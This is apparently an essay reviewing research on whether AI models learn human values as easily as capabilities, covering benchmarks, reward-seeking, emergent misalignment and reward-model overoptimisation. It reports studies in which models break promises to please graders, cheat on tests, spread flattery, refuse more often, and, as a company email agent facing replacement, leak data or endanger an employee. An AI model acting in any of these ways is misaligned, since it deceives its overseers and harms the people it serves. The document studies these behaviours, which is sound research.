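Leaked answers can affect both kinds of test. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that most developers neither track nor disclose whether their models have trained on benchmark data.

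### How the comparison of 2024 has dated

In May 2024, Millidge pointed out that language models judged ethical cases about as well as people did, while agents struggled. Capabilities have since improved quickly. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the best score on OSWorld, a test of simple tasks on a computer, rose from 24.5% to 72.6% during 2025. The record on FrontierMath was 2% before OpenAI announced its o3 model, and 40.7% at the end of 2025. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that it had reached 94% by September 2026.

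OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a system explores and solves unfamiliar environments. On 96% of the levels, the model used its actions more efficiently than OpenAI's human baseline. ARC-AGI-3 is much closer than a maths exam to the skill Millidge thought was hard, though it is still a long way from running a company for a year.

Percentages can make such progress look more sudden than it was. Todd admits he underestimated AI partly because he failed to see that a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. The model of test scores gives a similar result. Without guessing, going from 2% to 4% takes 0.7 units of skill and going from 10% to 20% takes 0.8, but going from 10% to 12% takes only 0.2. By this rough conversion, the record score on FrontierMath rose by 3.5 units from before o3 to the end of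 2025, and by another 3.1 in the next nine months. At that speed, AI would cover the three units between the easy test and the hard one in less than a year. A lead of a year or two on benchmarks could therefore easily come from the choice of items.

The date of mastery also changes if the standard is human performance, as it was in Millidge's remark about ethics. Epoch AI gave 23 questions from the FrontierMath benchmark to eight teams of exceptional maths students and subject experts, who had four and a half hours and internet access. OpenAI's o4-mini beat the average team in 2025, when models still failed most of the benchmark.

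A high score on a coding benchmark can be a poor guide to mastery. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects, with automatic tests to check each solution, according to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 because, as its *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* explains, improvements increasingly reflected how much of the benchmark a model had seen in training. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that scores on the intended replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of the progress on the older test was surely real, but we can't tell from its scores when models learned to do the work.

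### Newer tests of moral reasoning

Models score 94% on extremely hard maths but have averaged only about 71% on a recent test of moral reasoning. Most of the missing 29 points seem to come from the way that test is marked, so the headline scores alone may not show that capabilities came first.

*MoReBench* (2025) contains 1,000 moral dilemmas. In some, a person wants advice, such as whether to force down a friend's unappealing cooking, and in others an AI agent has to act by itself. For each dilemma, experts in moral philosophy wrote at least 20 criteria for good reasoning, 23,018 in all, weighted from −3 (critically harmful) to +3 (critically important). Another AI model checks which criteria a response meets, so the benchmark scores the reasoning instead of the verdict.

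The models' written reasoning met 81% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice, but only 48% of those about weighing considerations against each other. Scores barely correlated with results in maths, coding or general reasoning, and the largest model in a family usually didn't score highest. Smaller models often wrote longer reasoning, which gave them more chances to meet a criterion.

In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026) attribute many of the low scores to the criteria. The benchmark's instructions call for criteria that most good answers would meet. Zhu and Lazar had GPT-5.4 check the 11,450 criteria for the 500 public dilemmas, and it judged 44% of them too specific. After GPT-5.4 and a second model rewrote these, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9% to 89.3%. Gemma 3 4B, which has about 4 billion weights, scored 89.0%, and GPT-5.4 scored 89.9%.

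Broader criteria are easier to meet, so the higher score doesn't prove that the models reason well. But the experiment shows that rewording the answer key can change scores on a value benchmark by 18 points while the models stay the same. The saturation index, calculated with the 500 dilemmas as the items, is about 0.95 both before and after the rewording, because the top five models were within three points of each other both times.

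Nobody knows what score would count as mastery. Zhu and Lazar point out that unless people do the same task, a score of 60% could be better or worse than human performance. *MoReBench* gives a partial answer, because experts wrote analyses of 30 dilemmas and the high-quality ones scored 0.53 to 0.55. The paper's formula runs from −1 to 1, which would make this about 77% of the weighted criteria, but its text describes a scale from 0 to 100, which would make it about 54%. On either reading, the experts' high-quality analyses scored far below the maximum.

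Zhu and Lazar also tested whether models can identify which considerations matter, by asking them to write their own marking criteria. Three leading models covered 84–89% of the experts' points. Four small models covered 81–86%, although their ordinary answers to the same dilemmas met only 53–58% of the criteria. This supports Millidge's view that language models pick up a lot of moral knowledge early and easily. But such knowledge may not be robust. Zhu and Lazar cite work in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgements by more than 30%, even in fairly clear cases.

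### Knowing what is right and doing it

All these tests measure opinions about described situations. Tests of behavior, which put the model in the situation, often rank models very differently.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared safety benchmarks with a general capability score built from 12 other tests. It used rank correlation, which is 100% if two tests rank the models in the same order and −100% if the order is reversed.

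| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text adventures | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

For comparison, the maths sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of 81.5%. Among the chat models of 2024, the more capable ones therefore knew more about ethics but tended to behave worse on the two tests of conduct. The correlations show that when models acquire moral knowledge would be a poor guide to when they behave well, but not whether moral knowledge or general capability reached a given level first. Ren and colleagues treat the distinction between knowledge and conduct as tentative, and recommend checking each benchmark's correlation with capability instead of guessing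 it from the benchmark's subject.

Later work supports that advice. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Tests of supposedly different capabilities, such as reasoning and knowledge, often ranked the models similarly, while tests of supposedly the same aspect of safety often ranked them differently. Accuracy on the BBQ benchmark, a common measure of bias, had more in common with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. It is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

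Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, looked at how the same models judge and act. R-Judge tests judgment by having a model read records of what AI agents did and decide which are unsafe. Models' accuracy on it, averaged over safe and unsafe records, had a rank correlation of 0.71 with their scores on MMLU, a broad exam of general knowledge. AgentHarm tests action by giving a model harmful tasks, and the model earns a high safety score by not carrying them out.

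Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score of 18 models, 0.89 out of 1, but its accuracy on R-Judge was 0.52, close to chance. Mistral-Large judged R-Judge's records fairly well, with an accuracy of 0.71, but had one of the two lowest AgentHarm scores, 0.24. Llama's high score may not reflect good values, though, because AgentHarm doesn't distinguish refusing a harmful task from trying it and failing. Incompetence can be mistaken for good values on a test of conduct, just as general knowledge can on a test of judgement.

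R-Judge also shows a drawback of Millidge's suggestion that a system in doubt can assume the worst. A judge that calls every record unsafe scores 0.69 on the benchmark's main measure, which counts safe records only when the judge wrongly flags them. That beats five of the 21 models with usable results, all of which can tell some safe records from unsafe ones. On the measure that gives safe and unsafe records equal weight, the same judge scores 0.5, no better than chance. It would miss no danger, but it would also stop an agent from doing anything useful.

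These panels are small enough to give misleading results. Wang and colleagues at first saw a clear trade-off between recognising safe records and refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, but the trade-off disappeared with 18 models.

Studies of what models say about themselves find a similar gap between knowledge and behavior. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) found that six models' stated values were a poor match for the actions they chose. *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) tested this in 4,941 scenarios and found that the gap persisted when models reasoned explicitly about their values before writing a dialogue. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue helped more than correcting the reasoning. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reports that larger models knew more of the right answers but were no more honest when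 pressed to lie.

### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

One small part of conduct that is easy to measure is whether a model admits that it doesn't know something. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model guesses instead of admitting ignorance, among the questions it doesn't answer correctly.

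The rates for leading models varied widely in autumn 2026. In November, Artificial Analysis reported 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort, which ranked second on the firm's index of general capability. Its October figures were 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. A model that knows 60 answers out of 100 will give about 24 wrong answers at a rate of 59% and about two at a rate of 4%.

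Guessing doesn't simply fall as models improve. The lowest guessing rate in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* is 1%, by MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A low rate isn't necessarily a sign of honesty, because a model that answered "I don't know" to everything would have a rate of zero. The rate also depends partly on skill, since a model has to recognise that it doesn't know something before it can admit it.

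Developers also use the term "hallucination rate" for other measures. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra first listed a rate of 4.2%, then 2% a few hours later, according to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026). Those figures come from OpenAI's own evaluation, so they aren't comparable with AA-Omniscience's.

Artificial Analysis (2025) blames guessing largely on tests that reward right answers without penalising wrong ones. On such a test, a blind guess at a question with four choices earns a quarter of a mark on average, while admitting ignorance earns nothing. If the test deducted one mark for each wrong answer, the same guess would lose half a mark on average. A developer who changed the marking might get a model that admits ignorance much sooner, even though admitting ignorance would be no simpler to learn.

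## Are human values simpler than the other goals that fit the same training?

Many alignment sceptics think that values and capabilities are the wrong things to compare, because training a system for both leaves open which goal its skills will serve. Several goals would usually earn the same scores in training. An assistant that cares about its users gives them honest, useful answers, but so does one that only wants high scores from its grader, the person or program that marks its work. Even if human values are far simpler than engineering, a rival goal such as wanting high scores may be simpler than human values.

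*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* splits the outcome into two components. Training favours a motivation to the extent that the resulting behaviour leads to its selection, and it also has implicit priors, which make some motivations likelier than others before any marks come in. This resembles Bayesian updating. For an intended goal $G$ and a rival $R$,

$$\frac{P(R \mid \text{marks})}{P(G \mid \text{marks})} = \frac{P(R)}{P(G)} \times \frac{P(\text{marks} \mid R)}{P(\text{marks} \mid G)}$$

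If both goals always earn the same marks, the last fraction is 1 and more training data leaves the odds where they started.

Suppose a goal's prior probability halves with every extra bit of description, as in Solomonoff's predictor. A rival goal that is 10 bits shorter than the intended one then starts out 1,024 times as likely, and training that both fit equally well doesn't change that ratio. Carlsmith expected the pointers to different concepts in a pretrained model to differ very little in length. Almost any goal would then take little extra description to add, but a difference of even ten bits could decide which of two goals the model learns. But nobody knows whether networks favour short descriptions this strongly. If the prior halved only with every ten bits, the rival would be just twice as likely.

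The number of rival goals also matters. With 100 rivals, each as likely as the intended goal, the intended goal has about a 1% chance of being learned. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of simple motivations that do as well as possible in training. It says there is little reason to single out reward-seeking, but also that it is far from certain that any of these motivations will arise.

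Training may also reward a rival goal more than the intended values. Some sceptics imagine a system with human-like empathy that spends part of its training wondering whether ten million calculus exercises help anyone. A system with a stranger, more single-minded goal would complete more exercises. Graders may also prefer agreeable answers to sincere ones. In such cases simplicity hardly matters, because training would select against the intended values even if they were the simplest goal.

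### Knowing what people want and caring about it

In his reply to Belrose and Pope, Soares applies this to the claim that values are easy to learn. Evolution selected people for passing on their genes, and people now understand genetics very well, yet they invented birth control. They knew what spreads genes but wanted other things, which used to go together with having children. Soares expects an AI system, likewise, to care about things that coincide with what people want during training but differ from it later.

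Soares also imagines developers training a system on records of the mathematician John von Neumann's thoughts until it thinks as he did. The system might well notice that it isn't human and consider how far its motives match those of its users. This would become more likely as it learned to think more like von Neumann.

Pope rejects the comparison with evolution, arguing that natural selection and the training of networks work through different causes, so an outcome of one is no evidence about the other. That weakens the birth control example, but different goals can earn the same reward in training whether or not the comparison holds. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) cite a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin at the right-hand end of a level but learned to run to the right instead. The two goals earned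 the same reward as long as the coin stayed there.

### Do capabilities have fewer rivals?

Sceptics give two reasons why capabilities should escape this problem. The first is that general skill improves performance on almost any training task. If someone accidentally trains a model on Spanish Wikipedia instead of weather records, the model will be worse at predicting weather than they hoped, but it will still be more capable than before. A mistake in training meant to teach kindness has no similar benefit.

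The other reason is that capable systems correct their own false beliefs but may not correct their desires. Suppose a model has learned the false rule that answers involving logarithms nearly always start with a 2. Eventually its simulation of a bridge will give absurd results, and it will track down the error because the error interferes with its goals. If training has also left it with a desire to make people psychologically dependent on it, it may notice that desire, but it will decide whether to remove it based on the desires it already has. People behave similarly. A pupil whose adrenaline spikes during a maths test tries to calm down, but hardly anyone who uses condoms tries to bring their desires back into line with evolution.

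Capabilities do have alternatives that fit the same training, though. Højmark and colleagues' other example is a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray. Suppose that 90% of the X-rays from one hospital show pneumonia and only 10% of those from another, with equal numbers from each. A classifier that recognises only the hospital is right 90% of the time. It does as well as a classifier that reads lungs with 90% accuracy, but it is useless in a third hospital. It won't correct itself, because it gets no information about what happened to the patients. A system can correct itself only if it acts, sees the results and has a goal that depends on them.

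So the sceptics' claim seems too strong as a claim about numbers, but rivals of human values are harder for people to expose. A hospital can test the classifier on patients whose diagnosis later became certain. To expose a rival of human values, somebody has to find a case in which the two goals lead to different actions, and then judge correctly which action is right. Users provide some outside correction by complaining when a system treats them badly, but a system whose goal is approval will learn from those complaints how to avoid complaints.

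### One kitchen, four accounts

Someone might hope that simplicity itself would pick out the right goal, by favouring the plainest explanation of how people behave. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that it cannot. They describe a person by a reward function $R$, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner $p$, which turns the scores into a policy $\pi$, the person's actual choice in every situation:

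$$p(R) = \pi$$

An observer sees only $\pi$ and has to work out $R$.

Suppose Ann has fruit and cake in her kitchen every evening. She eats fruit when the cake is in the cupboard and cake when it is on the table. At least four explanations fit this behavior perfectly.

| Account | What Ann wants | How she chooses | What a helper should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak-willed | Fruit (1 for fruit, 0 for cake) | Takes the best option, unless she can see cake | Hide the cake |
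| Reversed | Cake (−1 for fruit, 0 for cake) | Takes the worst option, unless she can see cake | Serve her cake |
| Fully rational | Cake when it is on the table, fruit when it isn't | Always takes the best option | Leave things as they are |
| Habit | Nothing | Follows a fixed rule | Nothing in particular |

The weak-willed account is not clearly simpler than the others, though most people would choose it. The reversed account puts a minus sign in front of the reward and the planner, where $-p$ responds to any reward as $p$ responds to the negative of that reward. The signs cancel, since $(-p)(-R) = p(R)$, and add only a few bits. The rational and habit accounts need little beyond a list of what Ann does. Every account that predicts her choices must contain the information in that list, so these two accounts are among the shortest possible in any reasonable programming language.

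Armstrong and Mindermann also think the sensible account of a real person is much longer than these, because it has to specify every bias and its strength, though they argue for this rather than prove it. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include the size of both effects. Watching the person for longer wouldn't help, because they already assume an observer who knows what the person would do in every situation.

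This is a serious problem for methods that learn values by watching behaviour, but less so for a language model that predicts people's judgements. People constantly explain one another's behaviour and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as rational, and that these assumptions go beyond a preference for simple explanations and don't come from observation. A pretrained model can presumably learn many of them from what people write, and use them to predict that most readers would want to hide Ann's cake.

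The result also doesn't favour capabilities as such. Ann's way of planning is half of the same pair as her wants, so it is equally hidden, and an observer can see only her performance. Similarly, a researcher who watches an AI system behave well cannot tell from simplicity alone whether the system wants to do good or to look good.

### A broad trait against a narrow one

Soligo and colleagues, who studied emergent misalignment (models becoming broadly harmful after narrow training), directly measured which of two solutions a network learns more easily. They used 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, which a model could fit by becoming harmful in general or only about medicine. Ordinary fine-tuning mostly produced the generally harmful model. It gave bad medical advice about 60% of the time and misaligned answers to general questions about 40% of the time.

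The narrow solution was surprisingly hard to get. Mixing in good advice on other subjects still left the model broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad. Diluting the bad advice to roughly one part in twelve removed the general misalignment, but the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time. Training did produce the narrow solution when it penalised the model for moving away from the original chat model's answers on other subjects. The model then gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

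The researchers trained three matched pairs of solutions in this way, using a single added direction, a rank-1 adapter and a rank-32 adapter. They scaled the trained numbers in each solution up and down, and recorded the training loss at each overall size. The general solution consistently reached a lower loss than the narrow one, and typically did so at a smaller size. They then disturbed the solutions with random noise:

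$$x' = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x + \varepsilon y$$

Here $x$ holds the trained parameters, $y$ is noise at right angles to $x$, and $\varepsilon$ sets the amount of noise. At every noise level, the loss rose more for the narrow solution. When the researchers removed the penalty and kept training, the narrow solution turned back into the general one.

The general solution is therefore simpler in the sense that a smaller change to the network fits the data better. But it moved the model's answers about twice as far from those of the original chat model, even on medical questions. If simplicity were measured by how little a model's behaviour changes, the general solution would be the less simple of the two.

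It isn't clear why the general solution fits better. One of the researchers suggested that the narrow model has to distinguish medical questions from others, and that its rare mistakes add a lot to its loss. For example, if the general model gives each bad answer in the data a probability of 50%, its average loss is 1 bit. If the narrow model gives 95 of every 100 bad answers a probability of 65% and the other five 0.1%, its average loss is 1.09 bits, even though it gives most of the answers a higher probability than the general model does. A commenter doubted this explanation, since models are very good at recognising medical questions. Another found the result unsurprising because, in their experience, it takes less data to change a model's whole personality than to teach it a conditional rule.

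If that is generally true, it should give good values an advantage over some competing goals. For example, "be honest when someone might check" adds a condition to "be honest". The advantage over "please the grader" should be smaller, because that goal is as broad as honesty and needs no exceptions.

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether good behaviour spreads the way bad behaviour does. They replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning data with realistic conversations in twelve fields, such as law and engineering, and rewarded fifteen traits, including truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The resulting model did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations than a model given the same amount of training without these conversations, and its average score across all 53 was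 9.1 percentage points higher. Thirty of the improvements and three of the declines were statistically significant.

In a stricter version, all the added conversations were about health. The model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations unrelated to health. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 0.14 to 0.40. Rewarding ordinary helpfulness on the same varied conversations produced no significant gains, so the reward mattered more than the subject matter.

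Some of the improvement could come from caution. The trained model refused or partly refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment evaluations, up from 13.2%, and 2.7% of everyday requests, up from 1.5%. But where neither model refused, the trained model did better on 19 of 20 evaluations. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results with an open model, GPT-OSS-20B, but got much weaker results with other models. They suspect that their synthetic data was not good enough for newer models, which also had less room to improve.

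These results favour the optimists when the rival goals are narrow. The model could have learned to be truthful only about medicine, but it didn't. However, the evaluations also have graders, so a model that had learned to work out what graders like might have improved in much the same way. Because of this, Jagadeesh and colleagues looked separately at the 16 evaluations that used real user data, where a model is less likely to suspect a test. The trained model did better on 14 of them, but by only 3.6 points on average.

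There is also only modest evidence that good behaviour is a single trait. Across OpenAI's models, the average rank correlation between pairs of alignment evaluations was 0.107. One component explained 28% of the variation in scores, compared with 15–21% when the scores were shuffled.

### What a model has read beforehand

A goal's advantage over other goals that fit the same training also depends on what the model learned before that training. Li and colleagues showed this with conversations about cheese in which the speaker preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie. These preferences could reflect a general liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or no wider value at all.

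The researchers trained one copy of a pretrained Llama model with 8 billion weights on synthetic documents that explained the preferences by affordability, and another copy on documents that explained them by pro-American values. They then trained both copies on the same cheese conversations. Afterwards the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on politics and culture. Since the conversations were identical, the difference must have come from the documents. In terms of conditional description length, each set of documents had made the explanation it gave shorter than the alternative.

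Li and colleagues then tried this on a more serious problem. A model working as a company's email agent receives information that it may be replaced, and has a chance to prevent this by leaking data or endangering an employee. The researchers first trained the models on synthetic documents about a set of principles, then on simple conversations that showed good behaviour. The documents explained why fear of being shut down can distort judgement and drew partly on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. Harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% of cases in Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3-32B. Training on conversations with written-out reasoning but no documents reduced the rates to 48% and 14%.

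The documents' advantage could disappear with enough reasoning conversations. In Qwen3-32B, both methods brought harmful actions close to zero. The documents also discussed self-preservation, which the test was about, so the result is weaker evidence of how a model would handle a temptation the documents didn't cover.

Developers can give the intended values a head start over other goals that fit the same training, which is encouraging for optimists. But the method did not depend on the values being good or human. It worked equally well for pro-American values and thrift, and a developer could presumably use it to favor much worse values.

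### Pleasing the grader

The rival goal that worries researchers most is reward-seeking, in which a model works out what its grader will reward and acts on that. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes it from reward-hacking, which means earning high reward through actions the designers did not intend. For example, a model might consider rigging a test, decide that a grader would probably catch it, and do the work properly. That model is reward-seeking without reward-hacking, and it behaves exactly as its developers wanted.

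Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found a way to tell the two goals apart by changing what a model believes about its grader. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of synthetic documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. A reward-seeker would break the promise more often after training on the first set, and a model that followed its developers' wishes would break it more often after the second.

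They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The models also sided increasingly with the grader on coding style, averaged over 14 evaluations, although the trend varied between evaluations. When the conflict in the documents was between two other parties, the models' choices changed comparatively little over the run. In a separate experiment, training gpt-oss-120b to cheat on tests raised its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

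This is the strongest evidence here for the sceptics, but it shows which goal became stronger, and simplicity is only one possible reason. The training run rewarded finished tasks and did not try to teach honesty, so little in it favoured the intended values over the rival goal. The effect may also depend on the model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect.

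*Physics of RL* suggests that reward-seeking might become a stronger rival to human values as training grows. In its toy model, more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to win, and enough diversity can make up for a very low prior. As an illustration with invented figures, suppose a model needs a separate 20-bit habit for each kind of task. Ten kinds then take 200 bits, and 1,000 kinds take 20,000. A general rule to work out what the grader will reward might take 500 bits however many kinds there are, so it becomes the shorter solution at 26 kinds. But a general rule to do what the developers intend has the same advantage over separate habits, so diversity by itself doesn't favour reward-seeking over following the developers' intentions.

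A trait can also spread without being simple or earning any reward of its own. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) studies this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection. In its simplest form, the change in a trait's average level $z$ in one round of selection is

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\text{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}}$$

where $w$ is the reward. Suppose half of a model's answers are flattering, and that 60% of the flattering answers earn a reward but only 40% of the others do, because the flattering ones happen to be clearer. The covariance is 0.05 and the average reward is 0.5, so the share of flattering answers rises by 0.1, from 50% to 60%. Another round takes it to 69%, although the grader never rewarded flattery. In a small simulated policy, the paper kept the reward the same and varied only how common a trait was at the start and how closely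 it went together with good actions. Traits that went with them became more common, and traits that went against them became rarer.

Kindness could spread in this way as easily as flattery, so the equation doesn't support either side. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) develops a related framework for measuring the separate training pressures that make a trait more common, and tests it on several kinds of reinforcement learning. The framework could help show whether reward-seeking grew in o3 because it earned more reward or for another reason.

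Soligo and colleagues' method could in principle rank the intended values against reward-seeking, by training one adapter for each on the same data and comparing their losses at equal size. It would be difficult to hold a model to the intended values during training. The researchers could use a penalty to hold a model to the narrow medical solution because they had many questions on which the two solutions gave visibly different answers. To separate honesty from the wish to appear honest, they would need cases in which the model believed that nobody could ever check.

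## Can values and capabilities be put on one scale?

A common scale has to meet three conditions. The same learner must start from the same point on both tasks. The unit must mean the same thing for both. The target scores must be comparable, so that reaching $s$ on one task is as much of an achievement as reaching it on the other.

Using one model throughout meets the first condition. The second is harder to meet because even a well-defined quantity can mislead. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how far two methods moved a model's answers from those of the original model. Reinforcement learning moved them much further than drawing many answers and keeping the best one, for similar gains, so they advise against using this distance to compare how hard the two methods optimise. Bits or examples could mislead in the same way if one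 task suited the training method better.

### Comparable target scores

Rescaling easily removes part of the mismatch between target scores. Epoch AI adjusts benchmark results so that guessing scores 0 and the highest attainable result scores 1. The correction can be large because faulty problems can lower the highest attainable score, and 43% of the problems in the main tiers of FrontierMath's first version turned out to be faulty.

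On a yes-or-no test of moral judgement, even a perfect predictor might match people's verdicts only 85% of the time, because people disagree. A score of 80% would then become (80 − 50)/(85 − 50), or 0.86. On a maths test with four choices and no faulty items, 90% becomes (90 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 0.87. So 80% on the first test and 90% on the second are about equally far along the range from guessing to the best possible score.

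Rescaling doesn't measure how much harm the remaining mistakes do. In Yudkowsky's fragility argument, losing 50 bytes out of 1,000 can destroy all of the value, and training could easily leave such a gap because the labelled examples may not include a case where those bytes matter.

Capabilities can be fragile too. If someone deletes 50 bytes from a 1,000-byte sorting program, it probably won't run. The list then stays unsorted, whereas a powerful planner with most of a goal still acts on it. Millidge replies that a planner can also stop, by treating any outcome it is unsure about as bad. Bytes missing from its goal would then lead to refusals instead of disasters, as long as the system can tell when it is unsure.

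One can compare mistakes by how much they would destroy of what people already have. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object to judging a system against the best possible one, because a system can fall far short of the best and still do good. They also reject the worst possible system as a reference point, since the main worry is AI that causes harm as a by-product, not AI that sets out to do the opposite of what people want. They propose two others. The *baseline value* is what people would have if nobody deployed the system. The *orthogonal value* is what they would have if the world followed some very simple course unrelated to their preferences, such as being randomly rearranged at every moment.

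Suppose the best possible system is worth 1,000, the baseline is 100 and the orthogonal value is 0. A system worth 200 achieves only a fifth of what is possible, but people have twice as much as they would without it. A system worth 20 leaves them with 80% less than they would have without it. A robot that knocks over a vase is also below the baseline, but only slightly.

Many failures of capability leave people near the baseline. An agent that can't finish a piece of software wastes some time and money, though a surgical robot with a poor grip can do much more harm. A failure of values can leave people far below the baseline, and the harm can be greater when the system is more capable. If the target is to do no worse than the baseline, a more capable system therefore needs a higher score on values.

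In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) had already given the fragility argument a mathematical form. They consider a very capable agent that pursues a fixed objective about outcomes, measure how many bits about people's real preferences the objective contains, and argue that a safe objective would need impractically many. An untrained robot that acts at random just falls over, but a superintelligent robot with a random objective might rearrange the world. Under their conditions, limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount prevents the catastrophe and still gives good results.

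They have in mind scenarios in which almost every outcome is nearly worthless, which comes close to assuming fragility from the start. It is also unclear how many bits are too many for a developer who starts with a pretrained model, because people's writing already contains a lot of information about their preferences.

### Optimising hard against an imperfect judge

Gao and colleagues tested a mild version of this danger. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion weights in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on 90,000 of its choices between pairs of answers. They then optimised a language model's answers against one of the smaller reward models and scored those answers with the large one.

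The large judge's score first rose and then fell. When the system draws $n$ answers and submits the one the small judge scores highest, the large judge's score follows

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d^2 = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

Here $\alpha$ sets how fast the score rises at first, and $\beta$ sets how fast the small judge's mistakes lower it. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta$ is 0.2, which are invented values, picking the best of 10 answers raises the score by 0.90. The gain peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers, falls to 1.16 with 60,000, and reaches zero at about 200 billion. The researchers chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

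Larger judges were harder to exploit. Judges that had learned from fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A writer with 6 billion weights exploited the judge no more than one with 1.2 billion did. This is only weak reassurance about Millidge's worry, a system much more powerful than its judge, because Gao and colleagues tested just two sizes and thought neither model could deliberately manipulate a judge.

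These results are milder than the fragility argument suggests. An imperfect judge was well worth using, and the losses came gradually. However, the formula doesn't limit how large the losses can get, and a powerful system's plan could do far more damage than a poor answer to a prompt.

Later work found the same rise and fall elsewhere. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train no separate reward model. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), Yang, Guo and colleagues trained a model on medical questions, with a weaker AI judge marking each answer against a list of criteria. The score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then declined, while the weaker judge's score kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell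 about 22 points from its peak. Leaving out a random 30% of the criteria at each step reduced that fall to 18 points, and leaving out 50% reduced it to 16.

This problem can also affect medical and scientific answers, which mostly call for knowledge and skill rather than values. It can arise whenever a fallible judge's verdict is used in place of the real target. Arithmetic largely avoids it because a program can check the answer, as would any question about values that had a checkable answer.

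More human judgements improve a model's answers, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves a limit on how much $M$ comparisons can improve them in a simplified setting. The limit is the same whether people are comparing apologies or bridge designs. The comparisons cover at most $2M$ answers, and the best of $2M$ random draws from a bell curve is only about $\sqrt{2\ln 2M}$ standard deviations above the average. If every comparison is relevant to the question at hand, 1,000 comparisons allow a gain of at most 3.9 standard deviations and 300,000 allow 5.2. Doubling the 3.9 would take about 8 trillion comparisons. The paper's experiments used up to 300,000 comparisons, and their results followed the predicted curve closely.

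### Does caution help?

The small judges in these experiments gave high scores to bad answers. A single score doesn't show how uncertain it is, so a cautious system also needs an estimate of how far the score might be wrong. Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which pessimistic scoring, or combining several judges, reduced the damage. They also cite a proof that a system trained on the best-fitting reward can fail where one trained on a pessimistic estimate succeeds. That proof supports Millidge, but it requires the training data to cover the relevant cases, and Yudkowsky worries that the data may not.

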